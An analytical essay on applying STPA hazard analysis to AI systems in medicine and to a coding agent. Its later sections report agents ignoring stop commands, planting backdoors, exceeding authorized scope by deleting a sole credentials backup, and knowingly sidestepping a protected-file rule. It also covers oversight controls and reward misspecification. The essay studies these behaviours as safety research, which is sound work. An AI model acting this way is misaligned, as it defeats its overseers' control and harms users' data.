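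Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 22 loss scenarios. In UCA-2 the tool gives an incorrect or misleading diagnosis, and in UCA-8 its explanation is incomplete or unclear. In UCA-10 the clinician fails to review the output properly, and in UCA-12 the clinician disregards the tool's recommendations altogether. The loss scenarios concern algorithmic limitations, limited system resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. The study pursues only the last two areas. It excluded data quality and algorithmic failures from the start in order to focus on the interaction between clinicians and the tool.

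That scope is reasonable, but it leaves UCA-2 with a weak remedy. The matching guideline is to communicate the tool's status and reliability, which the prototype interface does with status indicators and a confidence score. The score helps when the tool's confidence is low, but not when the tool gives a high-confidence answer to a different question from the clinician's.

The five hazards have the same slant: over-reliance on the tool, aversion to it, unclear explanations, a breakdown in communication, and a misalignment between the clinician's understanding and the tool's output. By the standard of the *STPA Handbook*, most of these are causes, and the hazard would be something like "a patient with melanoma goes untreated." The safety constraint for misalignment requires the clinician's understanding to align with the tool's outputs. Presumably this means the clinician should understand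 the output, not agree with it, because another constraint forbids relying on the tool too heavily. Read literally, though, it would stop the clinician, who is best placed to notice a wrong answer, from disagreeing with the tool.

### Mental models without a training target

Hagiwara and colleagues list mismatches between the "mental models" of the clinician and the tool, meaning their process models, as one cause of unsafe control actions. Their example is an explanation that is technically correct but does not fit the clinician's mental model, so the clinician misreads it. If the module correctly highlighted a dark patch that influenced the result, a clinician who judges lesions mainly by their edges might mistake the highlighting for a sign of an irregular border.

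The study does not list what the tool's own model contains, but its diagram gives some indication. It marks the clinician's verification and the explanation module as places where process models may become inconsistent, but not the step that produces the diagnosis. The prompts for finding an inadequate process model are misinterpretations, delays and a lack of feedback in the tool. All of this concerns the patient's condition or the messages about it. Neither the model nor the rest of the diagram includes what the developers trained the tool to optimize.

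For a melanoma classifier, the omission may matter little if the training labels record which lesions were melanomas. It would matter more if the labels recorded which lesions dermatologists chose to remove. A tool that predicted those choices perfectly would also miss the kinds of melanoma that the dermatologists tended to overlook. The tool's output could then differ from the clinician's judgment even when both were based on the same visible features, because the clinician is judging whether the lesion is cancer and the tool is predicting whether a dermatologist would have removed it.

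### Agreement between explanations as a warning

Hagiwara and colleagues also tested a possible safeguard. They reasoned that if two methods of explaining the same diagnosis disagree, the explanation may be unreliable and the clinician should look again. They ran AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on 40 test images of moles and melanomas and compared two pairs of explanation methods.

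The first pair, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, marks the regions of an image that influenced the result. Their agreement score is the area both methods mark divided by the area at least one marks. The second pair, TCAV and SHAP, rates how much each human-understandable concept contributed to the result. Their agreement score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of ratings, which equals 1 when both methods weight the concepts in the same proportions. The team counted 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low.

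| Pair of methods | Mean agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Image regions | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The image-region scores in Hagiwara and colleagues' study are evidence against their conclusion that disagreement is a practical signal of risk. The scores have a mean of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, so at least four images in five must have scored below 0.4, whatever the shape of the distribution. A warning at that threshold would appear for nearly every patient, and clinicians would soon ignore it. In the worked example, the tool classifies an unusual mole as melanoma with high confidence, and a "relatively low" region score of 0.363 is supposed to prompt a second look. But 0.363 is nearly three times the average, so the explanation was unusually consistent by the study's own figures.

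The concept scores vary more and might make a better warning. But Hagiwara and colleagues do not report whether low agreement coincided with wrong diagnoses, and no study has yet tested the interface with clinicians. They acknowledge that several methods may agree while all reflecting the same biased behavior. This is the main weakness for goal-related hazards, because a classifier that had learned the wrong target could still produce consistent explanations for its answers.

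The prototype interface also contains a large language model, which summarizes the explanations and suggests next steps to the clinician. Hagiwara and colleagues warn that clinicians may rely too much on the summaries. Suggesting a next step is arguably closer to a command than the diagnosis is. But it is not among the five control actions, so this second learned component has no action of its own to analyze.

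### A sepsis alarm and an insulin doser

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives a rule for when advice counts as control. One of its cases is a linear regression model from a Dutch hospital that estimates the risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in very premature infants before anyone suspects it. At the time of the analysis, the model was running in the background, and clinicians were not using it for diagnosis.

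They drew two control structures for the warning system's eventual use. If physicians may ignore the alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use the system, it moves above them and the alarm becomes a control action. The model and the alarm are the same in both structures, so the difference comes only from the hospital's policy. The analysis found 12 unsafe control actions in clinical use, covering physicians' orders for blood tests, their diagnoses and prescriptions, and alarms that are missing, false, late or too frequent.

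Neither diagram of clinical use includes what the developers optimized the model for, which comes up in a separate analysis of model development. In one loss scenario from that analysis, developers tune the model for overall accuracy instead of the trade-offs that matter clinically, and the model detects sepsis too late. This hazard is only partly goal-related, because a model that predicted every infection perfectly and early would satisfy both measures. The choice of measure matters because the model makes mistakes, and the measure influences which ones.

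Their second medical case, which was also at the research stage, is a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose. The agent controls how much insulin a pump delivers and when, and a glucose monitor sends readings to the agent. The patient has no direct way to send feedback to the agent or the pump. Rismani and colleagues identified 17 unsafe control actions, mostly about too much or too little insulin, and an initial list of seven loss scenarios. Five of the scenarios involve faulty sensing or a pump that is damaged or not synchronized with the agent. The other two are a poorly designed and trained algorithm and an improperly designed reward function.

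A companion analysis models the developer as a controller and the specification of the reward function as one of the developer's control actions. It identifies the risk that the reward will favor short-term drops in glucose at the expense of the patient's long-term health. This loss scenario concerns the agent's objective, so an agent with perfect glucose readings and an accurate forecast of the coming night could still give too large a dose after dinner if its reward counted only how quickly glucose fell. The analysts needed no new kind of diagram to find this, but they had to include the developer.

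The insulin study therefore answers the three questions more fully than the skin-lesion study. It includes unsafe control actions that capture the behavior and a loss scenario that identifies the objective, but no resulting requirement, because writing requirements is outside the scope of the accompanying guideline.

The guideline is less clear about where a controller's goal belongs. It places all four of systems theory's conditions for control, including the goal condition, in the process model. Elsewhere, Rismani and colleagues describe the insulin agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm, which puts the objective in the control algorithm instead. Even so, the guideline prompts analysts to write the objective down, which the skin-lesion diagram does not do.

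### Radiotherapy software and its users

In radiotherapy, analysts have mostly left out the software's objective, which is sensible for some machines. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) studied a machine that follows a moving target, such as a tumor, and adjusts the radiation beam during treatment. It takes an X-ray image every three to six seconds and, for targets that move with breathing, also monitors the surface of the body. The software keeps a model of the target's motion and can rebuild it during treatment.

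The team's control structure runs from the radiation oncologist to the patient and has 12 subsystems and 21 control actions. The team identified 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios, and examined 61 of the scenarios in detail. They treated the vendor's tracking and delivery software as black boxes because the hospital controls only the settings. They recorded goals and mental models for the human decision-makers. For hardware and software, they recorded responsibilities, a control algorithm and a process model, but had no separate entry for goals.

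Little is lost here because the machine adapts only its estimate of the target's position to the patient. A threshold that staff can read and change determines how far the target may stray before the beam pauses. A bad threshold is therefore a visible human error, and the analysis finds errors of this kind. In one scenario, a therapist assumes that the default settings suit the patient, and the threshold is too loose. The proposed remedies include testing how sensitive the tracking is to its settings and giving therapists a quick reference guide.

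Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, model staff as the only controllers and the software systems as what they control. Staff at Massachusetts General Hospital use the system to create a new treatment plan from a scan taken on the day of treatment. The physicists identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions. The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission, rushing, and poor training.

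Only one of the twelve recurring causes listed, "software failure or downtime", concerns the software. Foote and colleagues note that most unsafe control actions arose from interactions between users and the system, not from system failures. This is largely because only staff could commit unsafe control actions in the diagram. The analysis still led the hospital to introduce credentials for adaptive staff, a team meeting before each treatment and a peer review afterward. But the diagram would not prompt analysts to ask whether the software was aiming at the right plan.

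### A risk score that predicted cost

A commercial algorithm used by US health systems shows how these choices can affect a goal-related hazard. The health systems used it to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, not illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

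Even a perfect forecast of costs would still rank a very sick patient who rarely gets care below a healthier patient who gets plenty. Cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so the usual checks on a model could have missed the problem.

None of the clinical analyses covered this algorithm, but their control structures can be tried on it:

| Structure | Role of the risk score | Place for the wrong target |
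|---|---|---|
| Hagiwara and colleagues | Output of a controller | Outside the scope, with data and algorithm problems |
| Rismani and colleagues | Feedback or command, depending on policy | A developer's choice of label or reward |
| Hindmarsh and colleagues | Output of a vendor's black box | None inside the box |
| Foote and colleagues | Output of software that staff operate | None among the recurring causes |

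In the skin-lesion structure, UCA-2 would cover the bad score if the analysts judged "incorrect" against illness. If they judged it against cost, the score would count as correct, and the safeguards would work as intended but miss the problem. The tool's confidence could be high, the explanation methods could identify the same entries in the patient's record as raising the score, and the clinician could understand the explanation. The interface includes notes on the tool's intended use and limitations, and a plain statement there that the score predicts spending might have alerted someone.

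Only the control structures of Rismani and colleagues have a natural place for the error, and an analyst using them could still miss it. One of their data hazards is a mislabeled training set, but the cost figures may have been accurate. A better fit is their loss scenario in which the data team does not consult physicians about what data to collect, because a physician might have objected that spending is a poor measure of need.

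Hindmarsh and colleagues set their boundary by what the hospital controls, which would exclude the target a commercial algorithm is trained to predict. This reflects a real obstacle, which Obermeyer and colleagues explain in the opening of their 2019 paper (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). Such algorithms are usually proprietary, and without the training data, objective function and prediction method, outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises. But a hospital can still compare the scores with signs of illness in its own patients. One hazard in the tomotherapy analysis, that adapting the treatment does not improve outcomes or quality of life, would encourage this kind of check. An equivalent hazard for the care program, "the program does not reach the sickest patients", would reveal the problem without anyone needing access to the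 algorithm's internals.

A study of a controller whose rules are written by people, not learned, suggests a simpler remedy. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied STPA to the alerts that clinicians see at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, modeling the alert system as a controller. Staff record the reason for each rule when they approve it, but nothing links that reason to the rule once it is in use, and three or four people manage thousands of rules. Thomas and colleagues recommend storing each rule's rationale and clinical objective with the rule. A similar record for the risk score might have read "predicts cost; used to find patients who need more care", and a reviewer could have seen that the prediction did not match the use.

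### The case for analyzing the clinician's decision

Defenders of the user-centered approach can reply that an advisory tool issues no commands, since it does not prescribe drugs or enroll anyone in a program. Hagiwara and colleagues point out that current rules require a health professional to verify a computer-aided diagnosis before giving it to the patient. The clinician's decision is therefore the last chance to prevent harm. The hospital can also train its staff but usually cannot retrain a vendor's model. A clinician who examines the patient properly can catch a bad recommendation whether it came from a blurred image or a badly chosen training target.

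This is convincing for the skin lesion, where the clinician has the patient in the room and can order a biopsy. It is much weaker when the tool influences which patients get attention. Rismani and colleagues include a scenario in which a physician assumes that an infant is at low risk because no alert has come. Similarly, if staff review only the patients at the top of the list, nobody verifies the low risk score of a sick patient near the bottom.

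The user-centered approach can still account for the cost error if the analysts treat the tool as a sensor. Misleading feedback is one of STPA's standard causes, and a loss scenario could be "The care manager does not enroll a seriously ill patient because she takes the score as a measure of illness, when it measures expected spending." This scenario shows that the tool predicts the wrong target, and it leads to a requirement to change either the target or the label on the score. The analysts only have to ask what the tool measures, without attributing a goal to it.

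That approach depends on having a person between the tool and the patient, but no care manager acts on the insulin agent's output. If the agent's reward favors a fast drop in glucose, the resulting dose goes straight to the pump. An analysis of the clinician's decisions would cover only the choice to prescribe the device.

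## A coding agent modeled as a controller with its own beliefs and policy

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands, sometimes for hours between human checks. Like the insulin doser, it can act without a person approving each step, but it takes instructions in ordinary language and can misunderstand them. Carlucci and colleagues modeled such an agent as a controller and explained its unsafe actions by attributing to it beliefs about its task and a learned policy. Their analysis comes closer than most to describing what a learned component pursues, except in the case of the most alarming action they list.

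The agent works inside a generic frontier AI company, which trains some of the most capable models and uses them to write its own software. Carlucci and colleagues based the company on safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents. They assumed that it already had sensible protections, including automated monitoring, human review of code, approval for unusual commands and restricted execution for at least some agents, because they wanted to know which risks would remain. They list six losses but concentrate on the loss of intellectual property, which Mylius (2025) had already analyzed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase.

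### Three controllers

Safety and security oversight is at the top of the control structure and can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with a response from a more trusted model. The company's software engineer can also shut the agent down, send it chat commands and change its permissions. The agent has two control actions, writing code and running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). The main process it controls is the codebase, and the agent is itself a controlled process for the people above it.

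Carlucci and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions, 16 for the people and six for the agent. Some of the agent's six are ordinary failures, such as not writing code after a valid instruction. Others are closer to what people fear from AI agents, such as continuing to write code after the engineer has told it to stop. None includes a motive, because STPA excludes motives at this step, so each applies equally to a confused agent and to one pursuing the wrong goal.

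The list omits the written explanation that the agent submits with its code. The team found a danger in this explanation using another method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which traces how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. A reviewer may merely confirm the agent's stated intent instead of judging the code independently. The STPA does not include explaining among the agent's control actions, so it has no UCA such as "agent describes a risky change as routine." A loss scenario about misleading feedback covers part of the gap, but only as a reason why the engineer or the oversight team fails to step in.

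### From 250 scenarios to 35

For the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft loss scenarios for every UCA, covering each of Thomas's four classes. The model produced about 250, which the team verified. They found these far too specific for such a simple control structure, so they had a separate instance of the model group them into general scenarios. They report about 30 general scenarios, but the published table lists 35.

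Verifying the scenarios can remove bad ones, but it can't add any that were missed. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

The grouping step seems to have reduced coverage considerably. The 22 UCAs and four classes make 88 combinations, so the original draft had about three scenarios for each. The condensed table has none for 30 of them. It covers 47 of the 64 combinations for the people's actions but only 11 of the 24 for the agent's.

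Some of these gaps are probably links that were left unrecorded. Carlucci and colleagues never link a general scenario to more than four UCAs, even though a broken connection between controller and process could block almost any command. The links look more like examples than a full record. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that nobody thought of the cause, but readers have no other evidence.

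Thomas (2024) recommends the opposite order, in which the analyst starts with a few broad scenarios, which are easy to review for gaps, and adds detail only where no solution has been found. His list of causes for unsafe action despite correct feedback begins with the controller's desired end states, so an analyst who applied it to all six of the agent's UCAs would have to ask what the agent was trying to achieve in each case. An analyst who sorts hundreds of finished scenarios by similarity is never prompted to ask this, and can lose a rare cause in a larger group.

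*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues more broadly that analysts who use a language model for STPA examine the target system but never the tool. It applies STPA to the tool and finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the model or a report released with unresolved errors. A more relevant hazard for the coding-agent study would be that the tool drops every scenario in one class for a particular UCA. A simple check that each UCA still had a scenario in each class would have flagged all 30 gaps.

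### A misread task and a bias toward finishing

Carlucci and colleagues link 13 of the 35 general scenarios to at least one of the agent's actions:

| Unsafe control action by the agent | General scenarios linked to it |
|---|---|
| Does not write code after a valid instruction | Idea of harm that misses the actual harm; lack of expertise; feedback that measures the wrong thing; outdated feedback; safe output that creates a vulnerability in combination with the existing system |
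| Writes code containing vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content | Over-trust |
| Writes code before it has the full specification | Completion bias; missing or delayed feedback; ambiguous feedback; harmful output that automated systems have already picked up |
| Writes code after a cancellation or stop command | Over-trust; misread scope; completion bias |
| Runs commands beyond the scope of the task | Misread scope; information from the wrong context |
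| Does not run commands that the task needs | Working around a restriction |

Most of these scenarios concern the agent's information or beliefs. In the misread-scope scenario, the agent takes the task to be broader or narrower than the person who assigned it intended. Only the completion bias scenario describes the agent's policy as learned. In it, the "learned policy prioritises task completion or rapid action initiation" over obeying stop signals or waiting for complete information.

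Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the unused files in a project and types "stop" halfway through. An agent that wrongly believes the request includes a neighboring project will delete too much. If that false belief is the only cause, telling the agent where the project ends will fix the problem. An agent with a completion bias may know where the project ends and register the stop command but delete the remaining files anyway, because its training rewarded finishing tasks and did not reward stopping. More accurate information would not change its behavior. Completion bias is therefore a goal-related cause, but a misread scope isn't necessarily one.

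The distinction is less clear in practice. If training favored whichever reading of a vague request let the agent do more, the habit of reading requests broadly is part of its policy, even though each instance looks like a simple mistake. Conversely, the completion-bias scenario includes some simple mistakes, because an agent may start too early when it wrongly believes the specification is complete.

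Carlucci and colleagues use the term "incentive misalignment" for a scenario in which a controller knows the safe action but has an organizational or personal disincentive to take it. They link this scenario only to the engineer and the oversight team. With small changes, it would also fit the agent, because a training process that penalizes unfinished tasks also penalizes stopping.

### The case for an explicit process model and policy

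An analyst could treat this agent as opaque and still write all six UCAs. The analyst could also require the company to limit the agent's permissions to what each task needs, as Carlucci and colleagues do. Modeling the agent's beliefs and policy is worthwhile if it leads to requirements that the opaque model would miss. For example, the company could address a misread scope by having engineers state the limits of each task in writing. For a completion bias, it would have to change the training and then test whether the agent stops when told.

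*General agents contain world models* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to include a process model when modeling a capable agent. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Better performance requires a more accurate model, and someone who knows the agent's policy and goal can extract an approximation of it. So for an agent that meets these conditions, "beliefs" refers to a model it has actually learned. But the theorem concerns how the environment responds to actions, and an agent could predict that well and still misjudge what an engineer meant.

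The proof also assumes that the goal is known. Other methods infer the goal from a policy and a model of the world. An analyst who sees only the agent's behavior knows neither its goal nor its model of the world. If the agent deletes too many files, it may have the wrong goal or a wrong idea of the task. As with the care home's heating controller, the analyst needs an experiment to find out which. Here, the analyst would correct the agent's idea of the task and see whether it still deletes too many files.

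In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial and open-source agent products harmless tasks and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. When asked to tidy a folder, several of the agents deleted the only backup of a set of passwords and keys. Removing only the statement of what the user had authorized raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorized actions from 0 to 17.1 percent.

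The misread-scope explanation predicts this result, since the agent stayed within the limits when it had been told them, but the result is not conclusive. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given an explicit statement of its limits may match its actions against the text without working out the boundaries for itself. An agent with a completion bias that yields only to written limits would also produce the same numbers.

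In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that better information did not fully correct one model's behavior. They had three models continue 100 real coding sessions in a simulated setting, with a task that called for changing a protected file. With no stated rule, each model overrode or sidestepped the protection in 87 to 94 of the sessions, possibly because it mistook the protection for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against changing such files, two of the models stopped completely, but the test still flagged the third, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 13 sessions.

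In one of those 13 sessions, the model acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. That it understood the rule and continued anyway is good evidence of a goal-related cause. In another session, the model began to override the protection, then reread the rule and left the file alone, which looks more like a lapse. Moonshot itself has reported "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 and suspects training on long tasks as a cause, which is very close to the completion-bias scenario.

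Yet Carlucci and colleagues list only two causes of running commands beyond the scope of the task: a misread scope and information from the wrong context. They do not list completion bias. A company that worked from their list would make its instructions clearer. Clearer instructions were enough for two of the three models in Lim and Neo's test.

### Harmful code and its single cause

The agent's most serious unsafe control action (UCA) is "Writes code containing security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content." Carlucci and colleagues link one of the 35 general scenarios, over-trust, to this UCA, and 11 to the oversight team's failure to shut down an agent that is producing harmful output.

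Over-trust means that a controller has become too confident in the controlled process and has stopped scrutinizing its output. Here the controller is the agent and the controlled process is the codebase, so over-trust would literally mean that the agent trusts the existing code too much and builds on a flaw in it. That could explain a vulnerability, but it hardly explains a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system that somebody usually creates on purpose. A more natural interpretation is that a human reviewer trusts the agent too much and lets the harmful code through, though this doesn't explain why the agent wrote it.

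The table may contain a labeling error. Carlucci and colleagues link the scenario in which safe output combines with the existing system to create a vulnerability to the agent *not* writing code, which makes no sense because without code there is no output. They also number the harmful action before the missing one for shell commands, but do the reverse for every other control action. If they once numbered the UCAs for writing code the same way as those for shell commands, the links for "does not write code" and "writes harmful code" may have been swapped.

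On that assumption, harmful code would have five causes: a concept of harm that doesn't cover the actual harm, a lack of expertise, feedback that measures the wrong thing, outdated feedback, and code that happens to combine badly with the existing system. These are much more plausible, but none involves the agent's goals.

When feedback measures the wrong thing, the agent's goal may also be part of the problem. An agent might check its code with tests that show whether a program works but not whether it is secure. If the agent is aiming for secure code, better tests will solve the problem. But if its training rewarded passing the tests, it may recognize a security hole and leave it there because its training didn't reward fixing it. This second case involves the agent's goal but requires no malice, and an analyst who considers only the quality of the feedback would miss it.

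With or without the correction, the analysis includes an action that suggests a purpose but lists only causes that don't involve one. A reader who sees "backdoors" among the UCAs could easily assume that the team had considered why an agent might plant one. On the three questions, the study has a UCA for the behavior but no loss scenario that describes what the agent is pursuing. It does better on the agent that keeps working after a stop command, where it does give such a cause, completion bias.

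Sean Fillingham, a member of the team, had already worked on a paper that covers AI systems with the wrong goal, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). It models people as the controller and puts the AI inside the controlled process. Its loss scenarios include an AI that pursues goals other than the intended ones, an AI that ranks the intended goals in the wrong order, and a reward function that differs from what the people in charge believe it to be.

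Barrett and colleagues record several of these as flaws in the human controller's process model, meaning that people are mistaken about the AI's goals. They define what a process model would be for an AI controller but leave such controllers out of scope. Carlucci and colleagues do model the AI as a controller, so they would have to list a wrong goal among the agent's own reasons for acting. The only one they list is completion bias.

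### Hazards that describe oversight

None of the eight system hazards mentions what the agent pursues. Carlucci and colleagues list these states:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent verification.
- Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy.
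- The agent's task exceeds the range for which the company has validated it.
- The agent works faster than the oversight process can detect problems and intervene.
- The agent influences its own safety evaluation, monitoring tools or training data.
- Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

All eight hazards describe weak oversight or excessive exposure. They correctly leave out the agent's goal, because by the standard of the *STPA Handbook* "the agent has the wrong goal" is a cause, not a hazard. It is stranger that they leave out the state of the codebase. "The codebase contains functions that nobody authorized" could be listed as a hazard because it doesn't include a cause or a culprit, and it is the most direct result of a backdoor.

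Carlucci and colleagues derive 24 safety constraints from the hazards, with the same emphasis. These include restricting the agent's permissions, verifying its output, slowing it down and auditing its changes. One group of constraints concerns training data, but only to keep that data independent of the agent. None requires a change in what the agent's training rewards, even to address completion bias.

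Carlucci and colleagues study the system in which a company deploys the model because, they say, most existing frameworks for loss of control concentrate on misalignment in the model itself. They present their methods as complementary to evaluations of the model. They call their results exploratory and say that a full application would produce more UCAs and requirements.

Good evidence supports the focus on deployment. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 1.1 percent of runs in one product and 27.7 percent in another. Both products used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. A company that looked only at the model would have missed this effect.

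These reasons justify leaving it to others to measure what the agent pursues. They are less convincing as reasons to omit the goal from the list of causes, since the analysis already includes one learned bias. An analyst could add "The agent's training rewarded working code and not secure code" in one line, without inside information. The people who evaluate the model would then also know what to look for, and the analysis and the evaluation can hardly complement each other unless somebody passes on such questions.

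Even with that line in the table, nobody on the diagram could act on it. The engineer and the oversight team can instruct the agent, restrict it, shut it down or replace its output, but none of their five control actions changes its policy. In a hospital this would often be a real limit, because the vendor owns the model. Here the same company trains and uses the agent, and Carlucci and colleagues draw the system boundary around the whole company, including the people who could change the reward. The control structure leaves those people out.

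## Studies that add training and development to the control structure

Other studies model developers, whom Carlucci and colleagues left out, as controllers. Developers fit the role easily because they give instructions to a process (training) and get feedback from it (test results). Leveson's general control structure in *Engineering a Safer World* already has one side for developing a system and another for operating it, but nearly all early STPA work on learned components covered only operation.

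### Training as a control loop

The developers of the care home's heating controller choose the reward function, the simulated buildings in which the policy practices, and the release date. A training run based on these choices produces the policy, which the developers then test. They use the results to update their process model, meaning their beliefs about what the policy will do. A full diagram therefore shows the policy twice, as the product of the training loop and, once installed, as the controller of the boiler.

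A wrong goal can now appear as an ordinary unsafe control action (UCA): "Developer provides a reward function that counts complaints but not cold rooms, when some residents never complain." An analyst can write this without knowing anything about the inside of the network. Thomas's four classes of scenario then give four different explanations for the cold bedrooms:

| Class | In the training loop |
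|---|---|
| Unsafe action despite correct feedback | Tests show cold bedrooms, and the developer keeps the reward function because it saves fuel |
| Unsafe action from bad feedback | Tests record only complaints, so the developer never learns about the cold bedrooms |
| Correct action not carried out | The developer adds a penalty for cold rooms, and a programming error keeps it out of the training run |
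| Correct action received, but the process responds wrongly | Training applies the penalty, and the policy learns to heat only rooms where a light is on |

Each explanation requires a different fix. Analysts have written a lot about developers who choose a bad reward or lack the feedback to notice that it is bad, but much less about policies that learn the wrong thing from a good reward.

### The reward function as a developer's action

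DeepSTPA, a method that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds control loops for each stage in the life of a learned component: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers may repeat these stages as new data arrives. Arrows also lead back from deployment to the earlier stages, so an analyst can trace a fault found in operation to a choice made in development.

The worked example is an automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. A deep Q-network, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, decides when to brake. It estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent learns in simulated driving, so the first stage becomes "environment preparation", in which the developer designs the reward function and the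 driving scenarios. During training, the developer chooses the network's design and how often the agent tries something new. Evaluation follows in simulation or in real surroundings, and the finished brake has the usual loop of sensors, controller and actuators.

Qi and colleagues present five UCAs:

| UCA | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| UCA-1: incomplete reward function design | Developer, preparing the environment |
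| UCA-2: wrong hyperparameter setting (a setting of the training process) | Developer, training the model |
| UCA-3: the braking component does not provide the correct action signal | Operation |
| UCA-4: a convolutional layer's window or step size is too large, so it extracts too little information | Inside the network |
| UCA-5: the estimated value of the chosen action differs from the true maximum | Inside the network |

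UCA-1 describes a goal-related hazard from the developer's side. Qi and colleagues explain that the developer may neglect "secondary goals that the agent should fulfill", and the resulting wrong signals could damage the car or its surroundings or injure someone. For example, if the reward penalized collisions but not needless braking, the agent could brake needlessly even with perfect sensors.

They then describe the result as poor performance of the trained model, which is misleading because such an agent may perform extremely well on the measure it was trained on. It would then also pass a test that used the same measure. UCA-1 also lacks a context, though their format includes one. A fuller version would name the missing goal and the situation in which it matters.

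They also do not follow UCA-1 any further. The four loss scenarios and four specific requirements they publish all belong to UCA-5. One of these requirements does change the reward function, by adding rewards to guide an agent that otherwise receives them too rarely. Designers who use this technique, called reward shaping, assume that the main reward describes the right task and add the extra rewards to help the agent learn it. The extra rewards can even introduce a new wrong goal, unless designers make them cancel out over the whole task. For example, a braking agent that earned a bonus each time it slowed near a pedestrian might collect more by braking in short bursts than by stopping once.

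Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify UCA-1 without loops for the learning lifecycle. This is correct for the UCA itself, since a diagram without developers has nobody who could take that action. But an analyst who remembers to consider the training can still identify the reward function as a cause, as Hobbs and colleagues did. The lifecycle loops have an advantage here because they include the reward function as a control action, so the third step of STPA requires the analyst to ask how it could be unsafe.

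### Layers of the network

The other half of DeepSTPA, which models individual layers, is much less useful for analyzing goal-related hazards. It divides the braking network into parts, including convolutional layers that extract features from the input and an output layer that selects the action. UCA-4 is a perception problem, since the network discards information it needs. It is also arguably assigned to the wrong controller, because a developer chose the size of the window and could be listed instead.

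UCA-5 looks closer to a goal, since it concerns the values on which the agent acts. The true value of an action satisfies this equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the next action a′, γ discounts later rewards, and E is the average over possible outcomes. UCA-5 describes a gap between the network's estimates and these true values. Closing the gap makes the agent better at earning r, but if r does not account for needless braking, the true values do not either. UCA-5 therefore describes a lack of skill, and correcting it would leave a hazard that comes from the agent's goal in place or make that hazard occur more consistently.

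Listing the layers cannot reveal a wrong goal either. Two networks with identical layers can have different goals, because training them on different rewards changes only their weights. An engineer might learn something about the goal by studying a particular network's weights after training, but DeepSTPA's layer diagram describes only the design.

### The comparison with ordinary STPA

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learned components. Their evidence is a table comparing the two methods on six attributes. They rate STPA as identifying hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively". They also rate time, cost and difficulty as low for STPA and high for DeepSTPA. They give no totals of hazards, UCAs or scenarios for either method.

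The two columns are not a controlled comparison. The ordinary STPA column comes from a 2021 analysis by Sun, Li and Zio of a basic brake system with sensors, a controller and actuators. The DeepSTPA column comes from the paper's own analysis of a brake trained by reinforcement learning. The paper argues that a diagram with more control actions leads to more UCAs, which lead to more scenarios and requirements. That is plausible, but a longer list may contain more entries like UCA-4 and none that concern the goal. A better test would be to give the same learned brake to several teams, some with the lifecycle loops and some without, and count how many in each group notice a flaw planted in the reward function.

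The large effort STPA requires may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each stage of a product's development and use, not counting the interviews and workshops needed to gather information. Getting companies to make time for the work may be harder. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies and concludes that STPA and similar methods could give useful structure to risk management but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

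### Teams, datasets and an image generator

The brake example treats development as the work of "the developer", whereas the 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues looked at how several teams share that work. They analyzed a text-to-image generator after holding workshops with 15 artists and interviewing eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They identified 22 UCAs in the preparation of training data, 16 in the combination of the image model with safety filters in a product, and nine in a filmmaker's use of that product.

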